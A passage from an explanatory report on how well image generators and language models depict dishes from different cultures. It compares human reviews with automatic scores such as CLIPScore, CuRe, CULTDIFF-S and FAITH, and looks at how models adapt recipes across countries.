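| Country | Correct dish, DALL-E 2 | Correct dish, DALL-E 3 | Correct dish, Stable Diffusion | Any food, DALL-E 3 | Disturbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 5 | 29 | 10 | 95 | 7 |
| Cameroon | 19 | 15 | 3 | 95 | 10 |
| Kenya | 23 | 39 | 16 | 81 | 8 |
| Nigeria | 18 | 16 | 4 | 95 | 32 |
| South Africa | 32 | 54 | 16 | 81 | 5 |
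| United States | 77 | 83 | 42 | 100 | 3 |

For Cameroon and Nigeria, DALL-E 3 nearly always drew food, but it drew the correct dish less than one time in six. Stable Diffusion often failed to draw food at all. Only 42% of its pictures for Algeria showed food, compared with 90% for the United States.

DALL-E 3 was more accurate than DALL-E 2 for four of the countries, but not for Cameroon or Nigeria. Better image quality didn't make the pictures more accurate. Cameroonian reviewers rated the quality of DALL-E 3's pictures at 99.6%, although only 15% showed the correct dish. American reviewers rated the quality of Stable Diffusion's pictures at 35%, but 42% showed the correct dish. Someone who has never eaten Cameroonian food would therefore be unable to tell from a picture's quality that it shows the wrong dish.

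The figures for correct dishes may be too high for the African countries. Reviewers considered whether a picture showed the named dish only if they had decided that it showed food, and Magomere and colleagues don't state whether the percentages include pictures judged not to show food. If the percentages exclude those pictures, counting them lowers South Africa's score with DALL-E 3 from 54% to 44% and Algeria's score with Stable Diffusion from 10% to 4%. The American score with DALL-E 3 stays at 83%, so the gap would be wider than in the table.

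### What was wrong with the pictures

Some of the pictures showed an ingredient instead of the finished dish. Prompts for ila alasepo, a Nigerian okra soup, produced pictures of raw okra. For mashonza, a South African stew of mopane worms, reviewers saw a bowl of worms. The generators had apparently linked each dish's name to an ingredient but not to how it is cooked.

When the generators couldn't draw an African dish, they tended to produce a generic soup or stew with random vegetables. For Algeria, they defaulted to vegetables and vegetarian dishes. Each such picture is an error, and repeating the error makes the food look less varied than it is. Someone who learned about Algerian food from these pictures might conclude that Algerians rarely eat meat. OLMo-7B did something similar in text when it suggested chicken and rice for dinner in dozens of cultures.

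The stereotypes were mostly in the tableware. Reviewers repeatedly saw rough clay bowls, and the crockery for Cameroon, Nigeria and South Africa often had generic "African" patterns that belong to no particular culture. One picture showed adalu, the Nigerian bean and corn pottage, in a rusted bowl. In many of these pictures the food was wrong too. The Algerian tableware was more accurate. Some pictures had Amazigh designs, which are typical of North Africa though not specific to Algeria, and others had suitable Kabyle pottery.

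The American pictures had a cliché too, as nearly all of them included finished wood, such as a serving board or a table. Magomere and colleagues treat this as neutral because no American reviewer called it a stereotype. That seems reasonable, since a wooden board doesn't make the United States look poor or old-fashioned, while a rusted bowl does make Nigeria look that way. Repetition alone therefore doesn't make a stereotype. A program that counted clay bowls and wooden boards would find that both recur, but it takes people from the place to explain why only one of them is offensive.

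### How far to trust the comparison

Each country had its own reviewers, so a gap between countries could come from stricter reviewers rather than worse pictures. The ratings for image quality offer a rough check, because the quality of a generator's pictures shouldn't depend much on the country. Cameroonian reviewers rated Stable Diffusion's quality at 99%, while the other groups rated it between 35% and 53%. The Cameroonians were evidently generous, yet they found the correct dish in only 3% of Stable Diffusion's pictures. The Americans gave Stable Diffusion the lowest quality rating, so lenient reviewing is unlikely to explain the American lead. The Nigerians do seem to have been strict, since they rated DALL-E 3's quality at 59% and no other group rated it below 84%.

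The results are less precise than the number of judgements suggests. Most generators received several hundred judgements per country, but these cover only 30 dishes, and five pictures of the same dish will often succeed or fail together. If the effective sample is closer to 30, the 95% margin of error is about 18 points for South Africa's 54% and 13 points for the United States' 83%. The 29-point difference between them has a margin of error of about 22 points, so it is probably real. The 15-point difference between South Africa and Kenya could easily be chance.

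Nigeria had only four reviewers, who judged about 300 pictures each, and most Kenyan pictures had only one review. Reviewers knew that every picture came from an AI model. They saw no real photographs, so there's no way to tell how often they would reject a photograph of the genuine dish, which must happen sometimes with food that varies between kitchens. The published results also don't separate reviewers who eat a dish regularly from those who had to look it up.

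The figures for disturbing pictures are the least reliable. Reviewers decided for themselves what "disturbing" meant. Those in Nigeria called 36% of DALL-E 3's pictures disturbing but used words such as "rotten", "gross" or "burnt" for only 0.6%, so they seem to have been objecting to something else. Reviewers also saw the box for disturbing pictures only after confirming that the picture showed food, so a frightening picture of a person, which the generators sometimes produced, would count only if the reviewer wrote "disturbing" in a comment.

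People also complain about AI pictures of ordinary Western food. *Appalling AI menu pictures keep going viral* (Mack, 2026) describes a visitor to a Hollywood night market who noticed such pictures on the menus of many stalls selling loaded fries, taquitos and smoothies. The web has plenty of photographs of French fries, so a lack of training data can't be the only reason generated food looks revolting. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem is, but they are a reason to give more weight to whether a picture shows the correct dish than to whether it looks appetising.

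The review doesn't control for how well known each dish is, and this is the biggest obstacle to drawing conclusions about cause. In the interview with Koltermann, Àfọ̀njá contrasts the poor pictures of amala with the much better ones of hot dogs. Hot dogs are known worldwide, while amala is little known outside West Africa. The comparison is fair to a Nigerian user, who wants to see the food Nigerians eat, but it can't show whether a generator would draw an equally obscure American dish any better.

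Many American dishes also benefit from a descriptive English name. For Stable Diffusion, comparing African and American dishes that appear about equally often in LAION's captions would help show how much of the gap comes from rarity.

### Newer generators, other reviewers

DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 date from 2022 and 2023. Later studies have used newer generators, though food is usually only one of several subjects.

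In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) hired three people from each country to judge pictures of 300 cultural items, 50 of them foods. One is banku, a Ghanaian dish that the researchers class as a dumpling. The generator drew a bank when the prompt contained only the name, and a man when they added "Ghana". Adding "dumpling" produced something like banku, but a Ghanaian would see a generic dumpling.

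Two examples from Rege and colleagues also suggest that fame matters among dishes from the same country. With FLUX.1, a generator from 2024, pictures of spaghetti and meatballs scored 0.93 out of 1 for how likely people were to find such a scene in their country. Pictures of saimin, a noodle soup from Hawaii, scored 0.46. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate high and low scores, so the examples don't show how large the difference usually is.

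CULTDIFF is a larger test of food, buildings and clothing from ten countries. Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, selected 50 foods per country and had Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1 draw them. Three people from each country saw each generated picture beside three real photographs and rated the similarity from 1 to 5. They also rated how well the picture matched its description and how realistic it looked.

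The photographs give raters a common standard and help those who have never eaten the dish. But they came from an image search, so a wrong result could become the standard. The table lists, by rank, the countries with the highest and lowest scores for overall similarity of food.

| Generator | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | United States, Spain, Pakistan | South Korea, Ethiopia, China |
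| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Mexico, United States, Pakistan | Ethiopia, China, South Korea |
| FLUX.1 | United States, Pakistan, Mexico | Indonesia, South Korea, Ethiopia |

Bayramli and colleagues conclude that the generators do better for countries they count as having more data, such as South Korea and China, than for countries such as Ethiopia and Azerbaijan. The high American and low Ethiopian food scores fit this, but the rest of the food ranking doesn't fit well. South Korea was in the bottom three for food with every generator, although it did well on buildings and clothing. FLUX.1's pictures of Korean food scored an average of only 1.55 out of 5 for matching the description. Pakistan was in the top three with every generator.

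Strict raters could partly explain Korean food's low scores, since the Korean raters also gave FLUX.1 low marks for realism. But realism scores for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium were fairly even across countries, and Korean food still came last with that generator. With three raters per country, it's hard to tell how much their strictness mattered. The difference between the two groups of countries was not statistically significant, which Bayramli and colleagues attribute to the small amount of data.

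None of Bayramli and colleagues' raters called any picture inappropriate or disturbing. The team had checked the pictures beforehand, and the United States is the only country in both studies, so this result doesn't contradict the Nigerian reviews.

*CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) tested newer commercial generators, OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Imagen 3, along with FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Raters from ten countries judged scenes of family life, religion, greetings, etiquette and holidays. On average, the pictures failed to meet the raters' cultural expectations 44% of the time. The pictures sometimes left out elements named in the prompt, as well as ones a local would take for granted, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding.

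Three people rated each picture, and they often disagreed. Their agreement on how well pictures matched the prompts was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement about dishes may be higher, because whether a bowl contains okra soup is a more factual question than whether a family scene looks right. Still, the disagreement is a reason for caution about the Kenyan results, where most pictures had a single reviewer. An average over many pictures is more reliable than one verdict, but only if the reviewers don't all share the same bias.

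Image generators have improved greatly since then. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), a comparison of 18 generators, professional raters gave OpenAI's GPT Image 1 an average of 5.25 out of 10 and its successor, GPT Image 2, 9.10. These scores are for general prompts, and the Cameroonian reviews show that a picture can look excellent and still show the wrong dish. A generator that can draw on a language model's knowledge may do better with rare dishes, since the language model's training text may describe what amala looks like. Testing this would require showing the generator's pictures to people who eat amala.

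Raters were still finding basic errors in generated food in 2026. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a generated picture meant to show friends eating feijoada, a Brazilian stew of black beans. A rater rejected it because the bowl held a brownish liquid with what looked like green peas. The home didn't look Brazilian either.

### Whether community collection can scale

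Magomere and colleagues call their approach "infinitely scalable" because social networks could in principle reach everyone on Earth. Hall and colleagues, many of whom worked on both papers, call the process "very hard to scale", which fits the project's record better. A dozen organisers spent months preparing and running a month-long campaign that collected 765 dishes and 372 usable pictures. Only 71 of those pictures were contributors' own photographs. The organisers had to delete other pictures because nobody could establish who owned the rights.

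The project has enough pictures to test a generator, but far too few to train one. Verma and colleagues' lowest estimate of the number needed for a person or style is 200. If each dish needed that many, 765 dishes would require about 153,000 pictures, roughly 400 times what the project had.

Reviewing pictures is much cheaper than collecting dishes. The 52 reviewers made about 6,700 judgements. If each took three minutes, the review would take about 330 hours and cost about $2,700 at the $8 an hour that Rege and colleagues paid. A large developer could easily afford to repeat it for every new generator and for many more countries.

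Finding reviewers may be harder than paying them. Bayramli and colleagues recruited raters through a commercial platform in the United States, the United Kingdom, Spain, Mexico and China, but through college communities in the other five countries, including Ethiopia and Pakistan. Students are easier to reach than the grandmothers who supplied some of the knowledge in World Wide Dishes, but they may know less about cooking.

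Volunteers have done most of the work so far. World Wide Dishes did not pay its contributors or reviewers. The organisers wanted to, but say they lacked the money. Some ambassadors hesitated to ask friends and relatives to work for nothing. They also worried about exploiting people's wish to see their culture represented, since it may be left out if they decline to work unpaid. A developer who uses the results to improve a commercial model benefits from that unpaid work.

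Àfọ̀njá told Koltermann that AI companies should invest more in collecting such data, and that proper funding would let the project pay people to ask their families for recipes that aren't online. Àfọ̀njá also asks whether the collected data should belong to the community that supplied the knowledge or the organisation that funded its collection.

Researchers are also trying to make better use of each community's time. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held workshops where residents of Kerala and Tamil Nadu helped set standards for pictures of objects such as a snake boat and a drum, which a model could then try to apply to new pictures. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a model trained on about 300 ratings from one representative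 of a disability community. The method still needs a willing representative from every community, and it was unreliable for the one community that supplied fewer ratings.

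## Automatic scoring of generated dishes

The 52 people who reviewed the World Wide Dishes pictures made about 6,700 judgements. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) report that their automatic score can process about 4,000 pictures a minute on one ordinary graphics card, so it could score that many pictures in under two minutes. This speed is a good reason to use it when testing a new generator on hundreds of dishes.

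The scoring program is usually another model trained on web pictures. If the web has few pictures of amala, a generator may draw it wrongly and the scoring model may not detect the error.

Rege and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call generative entanglement. Scores can come out too high when the scorer and the generator were trained on the same data. Three Stable Diffusion models scored higher than FLUX.1, Ideogram 2.0 and DALL-E 3 with a version of CLIP trained on LAION's English captions, which Stable Diffusion was also trained on. They also led with OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on a different collection, but by less. Stable Diffusion 1.5's lead over DALL-E 3 was 0.021 with the LAION-trained CLIP and 0.007 with OpenAI's, so the shared data probably explains only part of the lead.

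### How a wrong dish can score well

Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to grade captions, and researchers now also use it to grade generated pictures. It rescales the cosine similarity that filters also use to select training data. With c and v as CLIP's lists of numbers for the text and the picture, the score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0).

The cosine usually falls between 0 and 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches this range to run from 0 to 1.

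CLIPScore works well for common things. In one test, each photograph had a correct caption and a copy with one noun changed, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The correct caption scored higher 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. CLIPScore did worse on news captions, which require background knowledge, as does telling two West African stews apart.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt is "a photo of amala, a Nigerian dish".

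| Picture | Cosine | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Amala on a white plate | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Red stew in a clay bowl on a patterned cloth | 0.28 | 0.70 |

If the word "amala" was rare in CLIP's training data, CLIP's numerical representation of the text depends mostly on the words "Nigerian dish". A clichéd picture of the wrong food then scores higher than a correct picture of amala.

Question-answering methods score a picture on each part of the prompt separately. In *TIFA* (2023), a program writes questions with expected answers for each prompt, and a vision-language model answers them from the picture. The score is the share of answers that match. A request for "adalu, a Nigerian dish, served on a plate" might lead to four questions: whether the picture shows food, whether there is a plate, whether the food is on it, and whether the food is adalu. A plate of the wrong stew passes the first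 three and scores 75%, or 100% if the vision-language model can't recognise adalu and answers yes to the fourth anyway.

Food-image researchers still use questions of this kind. *Training-Free Text-to-Image Compositional Food Generation via Prompt Grafting* (2026) checks pictures by asking a model whether a named food is present. It also uses a trained food detector, but warns that the detector may miss rare foods.

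### Ceramic plates and greasy food

Magomere and colleagues tried both kinds of score on the World Wide Dishes pictures. They had LLaVA, an open vision-language model, answer multiple-choice questions about details such as the setting, utensils and tableware, and compared the answers across continents. They did not use it to check whether the dish was correct, because they thought a model probably couldn't identify dishes that the generators couldn't draw.

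When asked what the tableware was made of, LLaVA most often chose "ceramic" for images from all three generators. Magomere and colleagues present this as a stereotype, but their reviewers had complained about rough clay bowls. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a fired clay bowl is also ceramic, even though the question listed "ceramic" and "clay" as separate answers.

Looking only at the most common answer can also hide differences between continents. If clay bowls appeared in 25% of the African pictures and 2% of the European ones, ceramic could still be the most common answer for both. Most people's plates probably are ceramic, so the generated pictures need to be compared with real photographs before calling the result a stereotype.

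For the second score, Magomere and colleagues used CLIP to compare each picture with positive phrases, such as "a photo of fancy food", and negative ones, such as "a photo of greasy food". They describe the result, s, as the difference between the two averages, which they rescaled:

score = 2(s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) − 1.

This gives the picture with the lowest s a score of −1 and the one with the highest s a score of +1. Zero is therefore the midpoint between those two s values, not the point where a picture is equally close to the positive and negative words. If s ranges from −0.02 to 0.08, a picture with s = 0.02 is closer to the positive words but scores −0.2.

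The published formula also seems to contain a sign error. It multiplies the similarities to negative words by −1 and then subtracts their average, which adds the averages for positive and negative words. If the project's code does the same, the score measures how much a picture resembles any description of food, whether positive or negative. The code is public, so other researchers can check this.

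Automatic scoring rated pictures of both African and North American dishes as negative for all three generators. The African result fits the reviewers' complaints, but American reviewers called only 3% of their pictures disturbing and judged most of the DALL-E pictures correct. Words like "greasy" and "budget" may be accurate for a burger. The North American result is also based on only 39 dishes, not all of them from the United States.

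Magomere and colleagues checked the score on the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring pictures from DALL-E 2 and found that it agreed well with the reviewers. Extreme cases are the easiest, though, and the North American result suggests that the agreement doesn't hold generally. Someone who accepts the African result because reviewers complained, and dismisses the North American one because they didn't, is relying on the reviewers, not on the score.

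### CuRe: how much help a generator needs

Rege and colleagues designed CuRe to work without real photographs of the dish. It tests how much a generator's picture changes when the prompt contains more information. For banku, the procedure is:

1. Generate pictures from the name alone, "banku".
2. Generate pictures from the category alone, "dumpling".
3. Use an image model to calculate the cosine similarity between the two sets. Call this φ(name).
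4. Generate pictures from the name and category together, and compare these with the "dumpling" pictures to get φ(name + category).
5. Do the same with the name, category and country.

The effect of adding the category is

Δ = 0.5 + φ(name + category) − φ(name).

Step 3 gave 0.83 for pierogi, the Polish dumplings, but only 0.49 for banku. Suppose adding "dumpling" to the prompt raises both scores to 0.85. Δ would then be 0.52 for pierogi and 0.86 for banku. A value close to 0.5 means the extra word changed little, which Rege and colleagues take as a sign that the generator had already learned what the dish is.

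CuRe gives a good score to a generator that draws banku as a generic dumpling, although a Ghanaian would object to such a generic picture. It may give a poor score to a generator that draws banku perfectly, because banku doesn't look much like a typical dumpling. CuRe can show that a generator doesn't recognise a dish's name, as when one drew a bank for banku, but it can't show that a plausible picture is accurate.

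Rege and colleagues compared several scores with people's ratings of how closely each generated picture resembled real photographs. The table shows rank correlations across all their cultural items, not only the foods. All the scores use the SigLIP 2 model. The sign of the third row is reversed so that higher is better in every row.

| Score | FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
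|---|---|---|---|
| Picture against real photographs | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| CuRe: name against category | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| CuRe: change when the category is added | 0.31 | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Picture against the name in words | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CuRe: picture against name, category and country in words | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Comparing generated pictures with real photographs worked best. CuRe's picture-based scores came fairly close for the two newer generators and need no photographs, which makes them useful for dishes with few. But the change score failed completely on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The text-based version of CuRe beat a plain comparison with the item's name by at most 0.04.

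A rank correlation, ρ, is easier to judge as the chance that a score and the raters agree on which of two pictures is better. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, this chance is

½ + arcsin(2 sin(πρ/6)) / π.

A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to 63%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Agreement was lower still when people rated how likely they were to find such a thing in their country, where the best correlation was 0.28, or 59%.

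Rege and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, to rate the pictures. Its ratings did about as well as the better scores in the table, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.40 when it was also given real photographs. But its written explanations often missed or made up cultural details, particularly for countries such as Nigeria, Ghana and Iran. One example was Ghanaian jollof rice. Newer models may do better.

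### CULTDIFF-S: a score trained on human ratings

A developer can also train a scorer on people's judgements, as Bayramli and colleagues did with the ratings they had collected for CULTDIFF. They paired each generated picture with real photographs of the same item. A pair counted as a match if people had rated the similarity at 3 or more out of 5, and as a mismatch otherwise. They added pairs of real photographs, some of the same item and some of different items.

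They then trained an image model to place matching pictures close together and mismatched ones far apart by minimising

L = (1/N) Σ wᵢ [yᵢdᵢ² + (1 − yᵢ) max(0, m − dᵢ)²],

where N is the number of pairs, dᵢ is the distance between the two pictures in pair i, yᵢ is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and m is the distance that mismatched pictures should keep. The weight wᵢ is the human rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

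This weighting makes sense for matches, since the model learns most from the best pictures. But among mismatches, it gives the smallest weight, possibly zero, to pictures that everyone rated 1, which are the clearest examples of failure.

CULTDIFF-S had a rank correlation of 0.18 with the human ratings on items it had not seen in training. Bayramli and colleagues call this notably higher than the results for three older measures: 0.05 for SSIM, −0.11 for FID and −0.14 for LPIPS. But FID and LPIPS measure difference rather than similarity, so their correlations should be negative if they work. The improvement over LPIPS is therefore small, from 0.14 to 0.18 in strength of correlation. Given two items, CULTDIFF-S ranks them in the same order as people do about 56% of the time.

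Rege and colleagues got 0.44 to 0.51 by comparing generated pictures with real ones using SigLIP 2, without training on human ratings. The two studies used different pictures and raters, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that a scorer benefits more from a strong image model than from a few thousand ratings.

More recent work also trains scorers on human judgements. The scorer in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* takes about 0.2 seconds per picture and gave low scores to three pictures that people had rejected, including the feijoada picture. Three chosen examples can't show how often it would detect a wrong dish.

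### Culture in Action: checking features one by one

In *Culture in Action*, Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025) tested scores on pictures of social activities, including meals, in 16 countries. For "elephant ant man", an Indonesian version of rock-paper-scissors played with the hands, CLIPScore was higher for a picture with actual elephants than for a more faithful one. Nigerian reviewers reported errors such as a picture of raw okra for a prompt about okra soup, and the same literal matching could favour that picture.

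Their alternative uses lists of visible features. Language models first list what a picture of the activity should show, covering the background, clothing, objects, actions and layout, and another step removes duplicates and errors. A vision-language model then describes what the generated picture does show. A program matches the two lists by meaning and calculates three measures:

- Alignment is the share of expected features that appear in the picture.
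- Hallucination is the share of features in the picture that match nothing on the expected list.
- Exaggeration is how much more strongly the picture matches a stereotype, such as red lanterns for China, than real photographs do on average.

The overall score, FAITH, is the average of alignment, 1 − hallucination and 1 − exaggeration. Suppose a picture of a family meal shows 4 of 10 expected features, 3 of its 8 features are unexpected, and its exaggeration is 0.10. FAITH is then (0.40 + 0.625 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.64.

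Malakouti and colleagues compared the scores with ratings by people from 11 countries. The table shows the results beside those of the other two studies.

| Score | What the pictures showed | Rank correlation with people | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Activities | About 0 | About 50% |
| CuRe, adapted | Activities | 0.10 | 53% |
| CULTDIFF-S | Food, clothing, buildings | 0.18 | 56% |
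| CuRe, name against category | Six kinds of cultural item | 0.30 to 0.38 | 60% to 63% |
| FAITH | Activities | 0.47 | 66% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | Activities | 0.48 | 67% |
| One person against another | Activities | 0.58 | 70% |

Malakouti and colleagues left out the category and applied CuRe to activities, so its low result is not a fair test of how it handles dishes. People often disagree with each other too, as the last row shows, so no score could match every rater.

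FAITH did much better than directly prompting the same vision-language model for a rating, which gave a correlation of 0.20. Alignment alone reached 0.41, so most of the benefit came from comparing the picture with a written list. The exaggeration measure relies on real photographs that Malakouti and colleagues collected from Google. They used CLIPScore to choose the best five for each activity, although their own results show that it is unreliable for this kind of material.

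Other recent studies also found CLIPScore unreliable. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), models edited pictures over five steps. CLIPScore rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2 on the paper's scale, while human quality ratings fell by 44%. In *CultureScore* (2026), 45 people from nine countries rated generated videos. Their ratings had a correlation of −0.22 with CLIPScore, which could be due to chance.

Feature lists would suit food well. A list for adalu could include beans, corn and palm oil, and the scoring model would need to recognise only these, not the dish itself. The comparison with real photographs could also show whether clay bowls are too common in generated images. But a language model writes the list, so its training data must cover the dish. People judged about 90% of the features correct for activities such as weddings and greetings, which are better documented than most Nigerian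 pottages. When Magomere and colleagues asked three older language models which utensils people use for each dish, the answers overlapped with the contributors' answers by 24% to 34% for African dishes and 40% to 61% for European ones. People who cook the dish could avoid this problem by writing the list themselves, which they would have to do only once.

*CAIRe* (Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that matches a picture to one of 6 million entries in a reference database. A model then reads the linked Wikipedia article and rates how relevant the picture is to a given culture. For generated pictures of general subjects such as breakfast and weddings, the model's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.56. But a picture of the wrong Nigerian dish can still get a high rating for relevance to Nigeria, and the program can't match a dish that has no entry.

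### When a score can replace a reviewer

An automatic score can replace human raters when the scoring model doesn't need to know the dish. Vision-language models can pick out pictures that contain no food, or that contain a person or text nobody asked for. This would have caught many of Stable Diffusion's failures on Algerian dishes. Models can also count bowls, boards and utensils across thousands of pictures, but someone has to count the same things in real photographs for comparison, and people from the place the dish comes from have to decide whether a pattern is offensive.

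For well-documented dishes, feature lists or a strong general-purpose model may be good enough to compare two versions of a generator, because random errors largely cancel out over many pictures. CuRe is useful for finding names that a generator doesn't connect with food at all. CLIPScore and CULTDIFF-S scores match people's judgements too rarely to replace them, even for these purposes.

None of these scores can yet replace people in deciding whether a picture shows the right rare dish, or in measuring the gap between countries. Suppose that a scorer accepts 90% of correct pictures and 10% of wrong ones for American dishes, but 60% and 40% for Cameroonian dishes, which it knows less well. Reviewers found the correct dish in 83% of DALL-E 3's American pictures and 15% of its Cameroonian ones. The scorer would instead give

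- United States: 0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.1 = 76%
- Cameroon: 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.4 = 43%

The gap shrinks from 68 points to 33, and scoring more pictures would not restore it.

Developers could correct for this by having people judge a sample of pictures from each country. If the scorer accepts a share t of the correct pictures and a share f of the wrong ones, and accepts a share m of all the pictures, the true share of correct pictures is

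p = (m − f) / (t − f).

For Cameroon, this gives (0.43 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 15%, which is correct. But dividing by 0.20 multiplies any error in m by five, compared with 1.25 for the American dishes. The worse a scorer is at recognising a country's food, the more pictures people from that country have to judge before its scores are useful.

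## Recipes, writing suggestions and food-logging apps

People ask AI models for recipes, accept their suggestions while typing, or photograph their lunch to find out how many calories it contains. Few ask a model to pick a dish's name from a list, as a test might, and a mistake can matter more or less in everyday use than it does in a test. A model that calls a Tunisian stew Moroccan may still give a good recipe, while an app that recognises bibimbap, a Korean rice dish, may get its calories badly wrong.

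### Moroccan couscous, Jamaican style

*Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi, 2026) compared how people and models adapt a dish to another country's cooking. The human recipes come from GlobalFusion, a dataset the same researchers introduced in *Crossing Boundaries* (2025). They started with more than 2 million recipes, kept the 135,385 whose titles name a country, and picked out 500 dishes. Each dish has reference recipes from its country of origin and variants from other countries. Couscous, for example, has 167 Moroccan recipes and 426 variants from 35 countries.

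They then asked eight open models for the same variants, such as a Jamaican version of couscous, and got about 1.3 million usable recipes. The models include Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B, all much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

Their measures of novelty compare the words of a new recipe with those of the reference recipes. One of them, uniqueness, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

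D = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m),

where p is a word's share of the reference text, q is its share of the new recipe, and m is the average of p and q. D is 0 if both texts use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. Suppose the reference text consisted only of "couscous" and "chickpea" in equal parts, and the new recipe only of "couscous" and "coconut". D would be 0.5.

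Two other measures matter more for the results. "Difference" is the share of reference recipes whose divergence from the new recipe exceeds a threshold. "New surprise" counts pairs of words that appear together in the new recipe but never in the reference recipes.

The researchers measured the cultural distance between two countries in four ways: by geography, language, religion, and position on a map based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. In the human recipes, novelty rose with cultural distance, most clearly for difference and new surprise. In recipes from all eight models, new surprise fell with distance. Difference also fell, except in the Gemma models, where the relationship was negligible. Most models matched people only on the share of new or missing words, the measure least related to distance.

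Carichon and colleagues conclude that the models fail to produce culturally representative adaptations. This result may be partly due to the measures, because many scores were close to the maximum. When the prompts asked for something creative, the average difference score was between 0.987 and 0.998 out of 1 for the two Qwen models and Phi-4. Nearly every reference recipe counted as far from nearly every model recipe, so the score could hardly rise with distance.

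The models also diverged more than people did when asked for a recipe from the dish's own country, so much of the divergence may come from how models write recipes in general. Qwen3's recipes, for example, averaged 425 tokens and Gemma 2's averaged 114. Gemma 2's difference scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.82, well below the maximum. A fairer test would compare each model's recipe for Jamaican couscous with its own recipe for Moroccan couscous. Carichon and colleagues acknowledge that they used only human recipes as the reference.

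They also ran the models with a repetition penalty of 1.4, which pushes a model towards words it has not yet used. This could raise the novelty scores. It may also explain why the models often listed ingredients but left them out of the instructions, since the penalty discourages naming an ingredient again.

The human recipes are an imperfect standard too, because a recipe titled "Jamaican couscous" may be by someone who has never been to Jamaica. The comparison shows how English-language recipe writers adapt dishes, which may differ from how cooks in the countries named adapt them.

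### Wrong countries and missing ingredients

When the prompt did not mention a country, the models named the wrong one in the recipe's title 25% to 50% of the time. They often replaced Taiwan and Japan with China, Spain with Italy or Mexico, and Tunisia with Morocco. Some of these answers may be defensible, since Tunisians and Moroccans both eat couscous.

Even when the prompt specified a country, the models named the wrong one 15% to 40% of the time. The repetition penalty may also have contributed to these errors. In vLLM, the software the researchers used, the standard repetition penalty also applies to words in the prompt, so it would make a model less likely to repeat the country named there.

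Carichon and colleagues calculated the share of the reference ingredients that remained in the new recipes. People kept almost all of them. The table shows the average for the six models that reliably followed instructions.

| Region | Reference ingredients kept |
|---|---|
| Caribbean | 85% |
| Asia | 83% |
| North America | 82% |
| Oceania | 81% |
| Africa | 79% |
| Europe | 79% |
| South America | 73% |
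| Middle East | 70% |

The paper's text says that East Asian and South American dishes kept the fewest ingredients, and concludes that less represented regions lose the most. The regional figures only partly support this. Middle Eastern dishes lost the most ingredients, but Asian dishes as a whole kept the second most, and African dishes kept as many as European ones. Keeping ingredients is also a doubtful sign of quality. Falcon and Orion, the two weakest models, kept more than the other six in every region with figures, although about 44% of their instructions were too short to be useful.

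Carichon and colleagues also report that the recipes converge on a few common ingredients. Of the 1.3 million recipes, 30% listed salt "to taste", 27% onion, 23% garlic and 15% oil. Chicken and rice similarly dominate OLMo-7B's dinner suggestions. But people also use plenty of onion and garlic, and the paper doesn't give the same counts for human recipes, so these figures alone don't show that the models' recipes are less varied.

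A test of typical ingredients found almost the opposite of blandness. It gave each ingredient a weight for each country using a method called TF-IDF, whose basic form is

weight = f × log(N/n),

where f is how often the country's recipes use the ingredient, N is the number of countries and n is the number whose recipes use it. An ingredient that every country uses, as onion may be, has a weight of zero. By this measure, human adaptations stayed closest to the dish's country of origin, while the models' recipes moved towards the country in the prompt. One model's Jamaican couscous contained mostly Jamaican ingredients and hardly any Moroccan ones. The models seem to combine universal staples with a few ingredients strongly associated with the new country, and to lose much of the original dish.

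The researchers found that someone who asks for a Tunisian recipe may get one labelled Moroccan, or one that leaves out ingredients people normally keep. They did not cook the recipes or show them to people from the countries concerned, so it is unknown whether the food tastes worse.

### Pizza, sushi and biryani

Models can also influence how people write about food they know well. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, describe an experiment at Cornell University with 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o, which appeared in grey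 when the writer paused for a tenth of a second. Thirty-six Indians and 29 Americans had suggestions.

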